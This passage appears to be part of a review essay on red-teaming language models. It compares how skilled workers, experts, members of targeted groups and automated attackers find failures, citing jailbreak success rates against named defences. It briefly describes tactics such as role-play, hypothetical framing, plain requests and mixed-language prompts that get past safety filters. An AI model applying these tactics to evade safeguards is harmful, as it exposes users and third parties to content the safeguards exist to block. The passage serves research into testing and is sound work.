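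The topic term adjusts for workers who chose more harmful subjects. The researchers measured it by scoring the short plan each worker wrote before a conversation. They had trained the scoring program on the assistant's replies, so its scores for human-written plans are less reliable.

The method also pulls each worker's estimate towards the average, most strongly for people who wrote few attacks:

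estimated effect = n ÷ (n + k) × the worker's raw difference from what was expected

Here n is the worker's number of attacks, and k is the ratio of the variation within one worker's results to the variation between workers. If k is 10, a worker who averaged one point better than expected over 5 attacks gets an estimate of 0.33, and one who did so over 600 attacks gets 0.98. Without this correction, many of the top-ranked workers would be people who made only a few attacks and got lucky.

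The researchers found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. Their main comparisons between models still held after they adjusted for these differences. But the estimates of workers' effectiveness reflect only how harmful the replies were, so a worker who repeated one effective request 600 times could rank near the top. And if the prolific minority of workers made most of the choices that trained the scoring program, the scores largely reflect what that minority considered harmful.

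### Methods that only one person found

A few skilled people also influenced the 2026 prompt-injection competition. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks, and the four that worked in the most scenarios each came from a single person. Together they contain 98 attacks, about 1% of the contest's 8,648 successes, so they would barely affect a count of successes.

A developer can easily miss a method that only one person finds. With a random half of the participants, the contest would have produced two of these four methods on average, with a 1 in 16 chance of producing none. The fifth family, written by nine people, would almost certainly still have appeared. These estimates assume that nobody else would have found the missing methods. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they knew the same techniques.

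A successful attack is also stronger evidence of skill when the target is hard to break. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A leaderboard that gives one point per success treats these attacks as equal. The researchers did not report how many people wrote the 44, so the result shows that attacks differ in strength but only suggests that people differ in skill.

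### Experienced red-teamers with a fixed list

Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, describe how experienced red-teamers attacked defended models for the data company Scale AI. Most of them had tested at least three leading language models before release. Each received a behaviour from HarmBench and tried to elicit it through an ordinary chat window, in up to five steps:

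1. One red-teamer had 30 minutes to elicit the behaviour.
2. If the result was only partly successful, a second person started again without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked any attempt that the red-teamer called fully successful.
4. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer started from scratch, and a second reviewer checked a successful result.
5. GPT-4o made a final check, to remove remaining false positives.

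The researchers tested 240 behaviours against four defences added to the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table compares the success of human attackers with that of the best automated single-turn attack.

| Defence | Human success | Best automated attack | Average time for a human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
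| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 16.5 minutes |

The CYGNET figure for automated attacks comes from the defence's developers, who used a different setup. Li and colleagues summarise their results as over 70% success against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates. That is accurate for LAT and CYGNET, but human success against RR was lower, and in their own tests an automated attack already beat DERTA on 35% of behaviours.

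The results are strong evidence that experienced people can break defences in conversation. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. But an attack counted as successful if the reply answered the assigned request, and the reviewers did not grade how much damage the reply could do. The range of harms was fixed in advance because HarmBench supplied all 240 behaviours, and the researchers left out its copyright questions. Even a 100% success rate would give no information about harms missing from the list.

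The study does show some variety in tactics. Red-teamers labelled each success with its main tactic, from a list of seven. The successes against RR were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 4.9 tactics, and those against DERTA as if over 3.9. In 111 of the 211 successes against DERTA, the main tactic was simply to ask for the harmful content. Skilled people have little reason to try more elaborate tactics when a plain request works, so their attacks on a weak target can look as repetitive as crowdworkers' attacks.

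Li and colleagues also published the attacks as a corpus of 537 conversations. The success rates imply about 700 successes, counting a biology test described below. Most of the difference is probably due to the researchers removing sensitive and export-controlled material, including many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security. Anyone who trains a model on the public corpus therefore gets fewer examples of some of the most serious harms than the experts produced.

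### Red-teamers without the subject knowledge

For the biology test, the researchers asked whether the same kind of red-teamer could recover hazardous knowledge from a model trained to forget it. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit and ended the test after 240 total hours of work. The red-teamers had succeeded on 22 of the 43 questions (51.2%), or about 11 hours per success.

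That rate is lower than against any of the HarmBench defences, despite the extra time. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need specialist experience to recover highly technical knowledge. The questions, the defence and the grading all differed between the tests, so lack of expertise may explain only part of the gap. Still, being good at getting around refusals did not make these people good at biology, so a developer who hires "experts" needs to say what they are experts in.

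### Pooled success in a public contest

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their success rates above 90% against most of the defences came mainly from automated attacks. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against a defence that marks untrusted text, 178 against one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and 69 against one that runs the model twice and compares its actions.

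The participants together succeeded on every case in a selected set of scenarios and defences, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. This pooled result doesn't show that the typical participant was skilled. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%.

The result is good evidence that the defences are weak, because a real attacker also needs only one success. It doesn't measure breadth, because the organisers set the scenarios, or severity, because it is only a count of successes. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers the details of any defences in place. This should help attackers find deeper failures in those defences, but it may draw their attention away from harms the defences weren't meant to stop.

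### Doctors who ask ordinary questions

Medical exercises come closer to testing breadth, at least within medicine. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 participants (clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals) wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work. The researchers ran each prompt on four versions of ChatGPT, and six medically trained reviewers reviewed the responses.

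The responses were inappropriate 20.1% of the time. Of the inappropriate responses, 51% contained factual errors, 33% showed bias, 24% could have harmed a patient and 10% exposed private information. Some had more than one of these problems. For 81 of the prompts, the oldest version gave an appropriate response and at least one later version did not.

Several of the failures came from requests of a kind nearly absent from crowdworker corpora. One participant asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September. GPT-3.5 gave the method as adding 280 days but counted only to 30 November. Another asked for a letter, to be left in the lobby of a patient's workplace, telling him he had brain cancer, and GPT-4 wrote it. Neither failure takes medical training to recognise, but the clinical setting mattered because it led people to ask about everyday work.

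The prompts covered seven categories of task, from treatment plans to summaries of records, and their variety was equivalent to an even spread over 5.9 categories. That is a broad range of uses, though all within medicine. The harm figure is the closest thing to a severity measure, but it doesn't distinguish between physical, psychological, emotional and financial harm. The teams also included engineers and students, so the results can't be attributed to the doctors alone.

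*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review that includes seven medical red-teaming studies, claims that teams combining clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists identified weaknesses more comprehensively. This is plausible, but settling it would require knowing how many of those weaknesses a team of clinicians alone would have missed on the same system.

### Experts as judges

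Specialists can also improve a corpus without writing any attacks. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to train a medical model, 160 paid physicians from 14 specialties spent two months reviewing training material that included about 10,000 adversarial questions in Chinese. They checked each question and answer for relevance, correctness and sufficiency. Licensed experts then scored the explanations behind the answers on five points. This work makes the training data more accurate, but it can't add harms that the questions don't cover. Residents, doctors still in training, made up 90% of the reviewers, and about half of them were in their first two years.

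Expertise may matter most in judging model responses. The practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues struggled to decide whether to count any willingness to engage with a harmful request as harm, or only an accurate answer that someone could act on. A chemist can tell whether an answer about chemistry is accurate and usable, while most crowdworkers can't.

A developer doesn't need specialists to read every attack. Ganguli and colleagues suggest letting crowdworkers flag the attacks that take special knowledge to evaluate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes comparing ordinary annotators' ratings with expert reviews to identify the content on which ordinary ratings are unreliable. This comparison is a useful check on the flags, because crowdworkers often don't realise when they lack the knowledge to evaluate an attack.

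### Why skilled people may still leave gaps

Coverage depends on how much people's ideas overlap as well as on how skilled each person is. Suppose a model can fail in 20 ways. Twenty experts each know how to find the same 12 because they trained together, while twenty crowdworkers each find only 3, chosen at random. Together, the crowdworkers cover about 19 of the ways, compared with 12 for the experts. If only specialists can find five of the failures, though, the crowdworkers can cover at most 15.

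The red-teamers in Scale AI's study were all American or Canadian nationals who spoke English natively and had university degrees. The company trained them in the same way, and their list of tactics came from its earlier commercial projects. Starting each attempt from scratch kept them from copying one another during the study, but it did not remove the influence of their shared training. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* raises a related concern about company staff, most of whom have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

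Developers also tend to give experts narrower targets, which makes sense because their time is expensive. The resulting corpus will look narrow whatever the experts would have tried on their own. For example, 500 attacks by biologists who were told to test for dangerous biology can't show that biologists would test only biology if they chose their own targets.

### What the work costs

The table sets published payments to red-teamers against what they produced.

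| Exercise | Payments | Per attempt | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers, 2022 | At least $60,000 | $1.54 | $4.41 |
| Public agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 | $0.10 | $2.77 |
| Public injection contest, 2026 | $40,000 | $0.15 | $4.63 |

The attempts and successes are not equivalent, because Anthropic's workers rated their own success, while the contests used judges and tougher models. Wan and colleagues warn that inconsistent ways of judging harm make such figures hard to compare. The payment figures also exclude staff and computing costs. Contests look cheap per attempt partly because many participants work for a small chance of a prize.

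Bounties can spread paid effort across a list of tasks. In the tests for *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow the right instructions, 127 remote workers in the United States each attacked 10 combinations of a system and one of 19 task types. Each combination had a bounty of $30 per worker assigned to it, usually $510 in total. If every worker took on all 10, the bounties would total about $38,000 on top of base pay. The workers' success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell from 36.2% to 11.7% of tasks after the extra training, although their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. The bounties gave people a reason to persist with difficult targets, but only within the 19 task types that the organisers had listed.

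Li and colleagues say human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. Experts cost more per hour, but the subject affects the total even more. At an assumed $100 an hour, 15 minutes on a successful HarmBench attack would cost $25, not counting failed attempts and reviewers. At that rate, the biology test's 11 hours per question would cost about $1,100. That would buy more than 700 attacks at Anthropic's 2022 rate, but perhaps none that a biologist would consider dangerous.

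### Comparing experts with crowdworkers directly

The closest these studies come to comparing experts with crowdworkers is the finding that Anthropic's staff discovered role-play attacks in informal tests, while the 324 crowdworkers missed them. But the staff also knew the models well and weren't paid per set, which could have made them rush, so expertise is only one possible reason. The researchers also didn't report which harms the staff overlooked.

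Other studies were not designed to test whether expertise widens coverage. Li and colleagues did not compare their red-teamers with crowdworkers on the same task, and Feffer and colleagues kept expertise fixed in their simulation.

In a fair test, experts and crowdworkers would attack the same model under the same open-ended instructions, then repeat the exercise with assigned targets. Researchers would compare the groups both at equal cost and at equal numbers of attacks, since the two comparisons may favour different groups. For example, $30,000 would buy 300 hours from experts at $100 an hour or 1,500 hours from crowdworkers at $20. Specialists who don't know who wrote each attack would grade the severity of the model's replies, and the researchers would count the types of failure that only one group found.

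Until someone runs such a test, a developer has better reason to pay experts to go deeper into subjects that need their knowledge than to expect them to widen coverage. The money will also be better spent if each new expert has a different background from the last.

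## Whether recruiting more varied red-teamers widens coverage

The case for recruiting red-teamers with different backgrounds is that people attack what they know. Someone whom landlords have turned away because of an accent can think of a test that others may never consider, and is more likely to notice when a model's answer repeats the prejudice. If everyone in a pool has led a similar life, their attacks may miss harms outside that life, however many they write. *STAR* accepts this argument and adds that pay can widen the gap when it rewards finding harms that are easy to identify.

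But people also know about harms they have never suffered. Racist language was a common subject in the 2022 Anthropic corpus, although most of the workers who answered a demographic survey were white. People of different ethnicities who grew up in the same city and work on the same online platform may also know much the same things.

Adding red-teamers of any kind usually produces some new attacks, so new attacks alone don't show that variety helps. Suppose 100 workers find 40 types of failure. Another 100 recruited in the same way might add 8 types, while 100 people with more varied backgrounds might add 15. Variety would then account for only 7 of the 15 added types.

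### Who the red-teamers have been

*STAR* reports that very few red-teaming studies document the demographics of their red-teamers. In those that do, most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and cisgender and had no disability, and men often outnumbered women. Researchers who did not try to recruit a varied pool probably had an even less representative one.

In the 2022 Anthropic study, 115 of the 324 crowdworkers answered the survey, and 82% of those were white. Because the other 209 did not answer, the white share of the whole pool could be anywhere from 29% to 94%, though the extremes are unlikely.

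The researchers also kept no record linking workers' survey answers to their attacks, so nobody can check whether, for instance, Black workers tried different subjects from white workers. The backgrounds of the 50 or so people who wrote most of the corpus matter most. If a group made up 2% of the pool and its members were as likely as anyone else to write a lot, there would be about a one in three chance that none of those 50 belonged to it.

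*STAR* deliberately recruited a more varied pool. Of its 313 red-teamers and annotators, 56% were women, and 55% were white, 24% Black, 13% Hispanic and 7% Asian (people could choose more than one ethnicity). But recruiting for variety in some traits can leave a pool narrow in others. Only 1% were 65 or older, 1.3% were Muslim and 1% were Hindu.

### Members of a group as attackers and as judges

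*STAR* also tested whether it helps to match red-teamers to the groups they target. Members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders carried out the other half as a control. The researchers expected members to be more familiar with the stereotypes and hate speech aimed at them, and so to write attacks more like those of real malicious users. In a separate comparison, members and outsiders judged whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

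| Role | Measure | Members | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Success against the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacker | Success against any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Judge | Hate speech violations reported | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Judge | Stereotype violations reported | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Neither gap in attack success is statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a useful difference. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. I estimate from the p-values that the true advantage for members could be from about −9 to +3 percentage points against the assigned rule, and from about −1 to +13 against any rule.

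Subtracting the success rate for the assigned rule from the rate for any rule suggests that about 15% of members' attacks made the chatbot break only rules other than the assigned one, compared with 6% of outsiders' attacks. Members may therefore have led the chatbot into different harms. But the annotators judged only the assigned rule, so the figures for other rules presumably come from the red-teamers' own marks, and members may just have noticed more violations.

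The judging results support that second explanation. Across both rules, members reported violations in 45% of conversations. *STAR* gives the outsiders' figure as 30% in its text but 38% or 39% in its tables, and the table figures fit the results for each rule better. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge something the user had said, and more often cited disclaimers as a reason to find no violation. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both groups, so part of the gap may come from differences between conversations.

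Judges affect coverage because a failure that no judge recognises enters the corpus as a harmless reply. A developer could therefore find more kinds of failure by matching judges to the target group, without collecting new attacks.

### Why equal success doesn't mean equal content

Suppose a group of Asian women and a group of outsiders each write 100 attacks that aim to elicit stereotypes about Asian women, and 26 from each group succeed. If the outsiders used clichés from films and the women used remarks they had heard at work, the two groups together could find up to 52 different failures. If both groups used the same clichés, they would find at most 26, with the same success rates.

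*STAR* also limited how much the two groups could differ by assigning rules and targets, so it couldn't show whether members would have chosen different harms on their own.

The researchers could still check whether the attacks differed, since they have the text of every conversation. Readers who don't know who wrote each attack could list the stereotypes it uses, and the researchers could then count how many appear only in members' attacks. Comparing embeddings of the red-teamers' messages would be quicker but might miss small differences in wording that only members understand.

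### Red-teamers who attack a stereotype about themselves

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied members' attacks more closely. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and often assume that their graduates are less able. Many people think it is fair to judge someone by their university, so outsiders may not recognise this as prejudice.

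Participants had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce harmful stereotypes about *jibangdae*. They chose the chatbot themselves, and 16 of the 20 used ChatGPT. The researchers offered templates for six tactics, with examples on unrelated subjects to avoid steering the attacks.

Participants made 82 attacks, averaging 6.7 turns, and judged the results themselves. They rated 52 attacks (63%) as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. Participants with higher scores for sensitivity to bias reported more successes (r = 0.49). These participants may have been better attackers or may have counted more replies as harmful.

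Many attacks drew on personal experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to play such a parent gossiping after an interview. Others used their own unease at a reply to decide what to ask next. Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might have accepted, such as advice that treated discrimination as a fact of life to be overcome through personal effort.

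The study is good evidence that members can produce detailed attacks on a subject that general lists of harms would probably omit. Participants believed that outsiders would lack the experience to ask such questions, but the study didn't test this or measure added coverage, because no outsiders attacked the same stereotype.

The participants' tactics were less varied than their scenarios. Role-play appeared in 37 of the 82 attacks. One participant used it in five of eight attacks, with a different role each time, such as interviewer, online community member or blind date. The templates may have encouraged role-play, since it was one of the six tactics they offered.

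### The emotional cost to participants

Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. Distress and negative mood both rose, with effect sizes of about 1, large by convention. Awareness of stigma also rose (0.7) and participants' regard for their own group fell (0.5), while individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and passive acceptance of the chatbot's replies. One participant said the replies felt like the opinion of society as a whole, because the model had learned from so many people. A participant whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to make ChatGPT agree that he was inferior.

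The study may understate the risks of doing this work professionally, because the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched participants for distress and limited the task to 45 minutes. They did not follow up with participants, so it is unclear how long the effects lasted. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking a stereotype about oneself from the effect of reading hostile text in general.

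Most participants nevertheless described the experience positively and were willing to repeat it. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Some were proud of finding failures that could affect other people like them. Participants earned $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

Developers who recruit members of affected groups should provide counselling and, as this study did, let them stop at any time with full pay. Developers could also reduce members' exposure by asking them to describe the stereotypes they know and having other people carry out the attacks. Members would still need to judge a sample of the replies, but could read fewer.

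### Two pools on the same interface

Adversarial Nibbler is an open online contest in which people look for harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Inel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first round produced more than 10,000 prompt-image pairs, about 1,500 of them with human annotations of the harm and the style of attack. The researchers sought participants from varied populations to find rare failures that standard tests might overlook.

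The contest was open to everyone, but participation was uneven across regions. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Going PLACES* that 57% of participants came from North America, 20% from Asia, 13% from Europe and 7% from Latin America, leaving about 3% from everywhere else, including Africa.

Rastogi and colleagues then recruited students through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, choosing cities outside the main metropolitan centres. The students used the same interface and submission instructions as Nibbler's participants. The table compares the resulting corpus, PLACES, with the Nibbler data that the researchers used.

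| Measure | Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-image pairs | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| People who submitted | 104 | 524 |
| Distinct prompts | 2,396 | about 20,500 |
| Prompts with a cultural reference | 74% | 58% |
| Prompts that mix languages | 42% | 20% |
| Languages found | 21 | 25 to 55 per region |

Only 83 prompts appeared in both PLACES and Nibbler. Cultural references were less frequent in PLACES but covered a wider range of subjects. Nibbler's references were more often to art, while the students who wrote the PLACES prompts referred more often to food, places, rituals, social relations and law.

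The students also reported harms that the submission form had no category for. Some Nigerian participants objected to an image of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. A Ghanaian participant asked for a surgeon from the Ewe ethnic group and got a white man operating on a sheep. Safety teams may disagree about whether an unlucky image is a harm, but they need such reports to consider the question.

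Of the comparisons in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how much coverage one pool adds to another, but the pools differed in more than background. The students attended workshops that encouraged them to use local metaphors and symbols. Supervisors guided them daily and checked their submissions, and each month the researchers sent examples of prompts to imitate or avoid. North American participants with the same training might also have written more varied prompts. The students also wrote far more prompts, which tends to raise the number of languages, and the language-identification program sometimes reported languages unlikely to be spoken in the region.

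Much of Nibbler's data covered subjects absent from PLACES, but most of that data came from a single participant, so one person's habits also account for part of the difference between the two corpora.

The comparison among the four regions is better evidence that background affects what people attack, because all the students had similar training. Prompts about religion clustered in the Indian data, while hate and harassment were more common in the Nigerian data. Coaching can encourage people to write about local customs, but it can't easily teach an outsider which customs matter. However, pay also differed, with the Ghanaian and Nigerian universities paying per prompt and the Indian ones giving fixed payments and setting weekly quotas.

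Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether mixing languages helps prompts get past safety filters. They translated the mixed-language prompts into English and ran both versions through two filters. Of the prompts that each filter flagged in English, 39% passed one filter and 25% passed the other in their original form. But the filters also flagged many prompts only in their original form. One filter flagged 5.5% of the prompts in English and 4.9% in mixed form, and the other flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing languages therefore changed which prompts the filters caught much more than how many, though errors in the automatic translation may explain some of the changes.

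Red-teaming was emotionally difficult for some students here too. The researchers budgeted for a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

### Native speakers and local harms

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts around a list of categories. The writers labelled each prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if understanding it takes cultural or historical knowledge. In one local prompt, written in Filipino, the writer asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group left out of the Philippine education system, should not go to school.

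The Aya Red-teaming corpus has 7,419 prompts, of which 4,890 (66%) are labelled global and 2,529 (34%) local. The local share was highest in Filipino, at 49%, and lowest in Arabic, at 19%. It was 42% in English, so local harms are not limited to languages that safety research neglects. The writers labelled their own prompts, and some of the variation probably reflects different ideas of what counts as local.

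These counts show that native speakers write many attacks that depend on local knowledge. They don't show how many of the same harms outsiders would have found with the same list, or how many unlisted harms the native speakers would have tried if they had chosen the harms themselves.

The corpus suggests that local attacks are useful beyond their own communities. When Aakanksha and colleagues trained a model only on local harms, harmful replies to global prompts fell by 77.8%, beating training only on global harms by 11.6%. For training, they used a language model to generate variations on 100 human-written prompts per language, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The result needs repeating on other models, but it gives developers who can't test every local harm some reason to collect a sample of them.

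Singapore's IMDA, which organised the 2026 contest described earlier, ran a multicultural challenge with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls it the first such exercise focused on Asia-Pacific. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) dates the challenge to 2025 and reports that it covered 10 languages and nine countries and used a taxonomy of cultural bias.

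These figures measure how widely the organisers recruited, not how much coverage they gained. A taxonomy of cultural bias would also steer everyone towards that subject, whatever their background. The stronger argument for public exercises like this is the practical one in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, that a public body can draw red-teamers from an entire country or region and help smaller companies that may not be able to test their applications alone.

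### An experiment that would settle the question

Only *STAR* and PLACES had a comparison group. *STAR* controlled who attacked each target but compared the attacks' success rather than their content. PLACES compared content, but its pools of red-teamers also differed in training, supervision and size. The other studies show that varied red-teamers write attacks that may be missing elsewhere, but not that variety was the reason.

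A better experiment would use three groups of 100 people. Two would come from the developer's usual source, and the third would include people from communities that the source under-represents. All three groups would attack the same model, with the same hourly pay and open-ended instructions. A limit of 20 attacks per person would prevent a few people from writing most of the attacks.

Judges from several backgrounds, who don't know who wrote each attack, would sort the failures into types and add new types where needed. The researchers would then count the types that the second and third groups each found and the first group missed. The second group's count would measure the effect of adding more people, and any amount by which the third group's count exceeds it would measure the effect of variety.

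Researchers could separate the effect of recruitment from the effect of training by randomly assigning half of each group to workshops like those in PLACES. To test matching as well, they could assign the same target to members and outsiders and compare the content of their attacks.

Researchers would need to keep the link between people's backgrounds and their attacks, which the Anthropic study lacked. They should ask for consent and store this link separately from the public data, because age, ethnicity and religion together can identify someone in a small group.

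The varied group would also need enough people from each community. If one in 50 members of a community would think of a particular harm, three members have about a 6% chance of producing it, and 100 have about an 87% chance. An experiment with three people from each of 30 communities could easily miss a harm that many people in one of them know about.

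## Human attacks compared with automated ones

Automated attacks can help test the explanations given so far. Pay, upbringing and distaste for a subject don't influence a language model that writes attacks, so if its attacks also cluster, those factors can't fully explain the clustering. The model's attacks may still cluster because of patterns in its training text, and because most automated systems search for whatever works, as contest entrants do.

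### Model-written questions against paid workers' questions

In their 2022 study, Perez and colleagues had a 280-billion-parameter model write questions that might open a conversation. They put the questions to a chatbot built on the same model and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. They tried four ways of getting the questions:

- asking the model for a list of questions, with no sign of which ones worked
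- showing it five of its earlier questions at a time, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies
- training it further on the questions that had worked
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each offensive reply it draws

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" compared human-written attacks with automated ones on difficulty (how often a question drew an offensive reply) and diversity (measured by self-BLEU). The human-written attacks were 2,598 opening questions from the Facebook chatbot dialogues that Xu and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers.

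The plain list drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The most aggressive version of reinforcement learning drew them more than 40% of the time, but its questions were much less diverse. A milder version produced questions about as difficult and as diverse as the crowdworkers'. No method, human or automated, was best at both drawing offensive replies and producing diverse questions.

About 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the plain list. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often came with an offensive rating, 37 appeared nowhere in the crowdworkers' corpus.

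The comparison is unfair to the crowdworkers. They wrote their questions for other, smaller chatbots, and their opening questions began 14-turn conversations, so some may have been warm-ups. The model wrote hundreds of thousands of questions, which gave it far more chances to find an unusual phrase. The researchers also didn't publish how many offensive phrases the crowdworkers elicited that the model missed. The study therefore shows that a model can find failures absent from a human corpus, but not whether people or models find more.

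### Why trained attackers collapse onto a few tactics

Reinforcement learning makes successful attacks more likely in each new round of training. Suppose an attacker uses one tactic 8% of the time, and that this tactic succeeds 30% of the time while the others succeed 20% of the time. If each round multiplies a tactic's share in proportion to its success rate, the first tactic makes up 83% of attacks after ten rounds. Real training updates are less regular, but a modest advantage can compound in the same way.

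In the most aggressive version of the 2022 study's automated attack, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it tended to draw a bad answer. The questions lost their variety when the researchers set a low penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

A developer can also reward diversity directly. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write prompts that made GPT-2-xl produce toxic text. The reward depended partly on how far apart the prompts in each batch were in embedding space. With this diversity reward, 31% of GPT-2-xl's outputs were toxic, compared with under 1% when it had no prompt. Without the diversity reward, the small model collapsed to prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", none of which elicited toxic text, so collapse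 can also produce ineffective attacks.

Even with the diversity reward, the prompts that worked were mostly about men, women, gay people and the police. The researchers rewarded distance between prompts, and prompts about the same few groups can be far enough apart to earn the reward.

### Measurements from 2026

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked how an attacker's attacks became less diverse during three training runs. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours and earned a reward only for successful attacks. Each run had 24 attacker updates, and after every two, Tava trained the defending model on the attacks that had succeeded against it.

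The main measure was the average distance between embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour, as a share of the distance before training. The table also shows how often the attacks used a hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing, first three updates | 6.9% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| Hypothetical framing, last three updates | 74.3% | 62.0% | 41.1% |
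| Diversity kept at the end | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| First attempts that succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attempts that succeeded, at the end | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The framing figures come from a second paper, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which appeared the same month. It re-analyses these three runs, so its figures for them are not independent confirmation. It also adds one new run for each of three training setups to find out what causes the narrowing.

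One new run repeated the original setup, in which the defender changed, and another kept the defender fixed. The attacker facing the fixed defender narrowed sooner, which does not fit the explanation that a changing defender forces the attacker towards the few tactics that still work. Halfway through, it kept 50% of its diversity, against 89% for the attacker facing the changing defender. By the end the two were close, at 52% and 55%. The third run, with smaller training steps, kept 71%.

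Attacks seem to narrow toward what has already succeeded. Those that resembled an earlier success on the same behaviour succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, whether or not the defender had just changed. Tava thinks rewarding only success probably caused the narrowing but didn't test a different reward, so the case for rewarding diversity still rests on experiments like the one by Casper and colleagues.

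These measurements have some weaknesses:

- The first two runs in the second paper were already 16 percentage points apart after two updates, while their settings were still identical, so chance could explain part of any difference between single runs.
- A program assigned the tactic labels, and no person checked them.
- Attacks grew longer during training, and long texts tend to lie closer together in embedding space. After a rough correction for length, the three original runs kept 67% to 72% of their diversity instead of 60% to 64% at the last update.

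Counting tactics would have missed some of the narrowing, and so would counting shared words. In one of the original runs, attacks became more evenly spread across tactics while those within each tactic grew more alike. In the new runs, overlap in short word sequences barely changed, although by the end more than 80% of the attacks in two of them opened with the same four words.

So a search that rewards only success can narrow the range of tactics even without a human cause. Contest entrants who adapt a winning template to each new scenario are probably doing something similar. Selection for success is a poor explanation for the harms that crowdworkers chose in 2022, because they wrote down their plan before seeing any reply. Tava's runs provide no evidence about that choice, because every behaviour came from a standard list.

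### Who succeeds more often

The largest recent comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a public site where people try to break AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand.

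People chose whether to automate their attacks, and those who can write the programs to do so may be more skilled. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, that difference alone would raise the chance of at least one success from about 8% to about 99%. The researchers classified sessions partly by size, initially labelling those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual.

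Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Success rates within 500 tries and within 8 tries differ in much the same way.

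Nasr and colleagues' contest allows a closer comparison, because people and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, fewer than the participants did as a group. Only three people attempted all 29, and Nasr and colleagues report that the best of them succeeded on 75% while the other two did worse than the search. The six-point gap between the best participant and the search is weak evidence that either was better, because people spent uneven effort across scenarios and the search ran only once on each.

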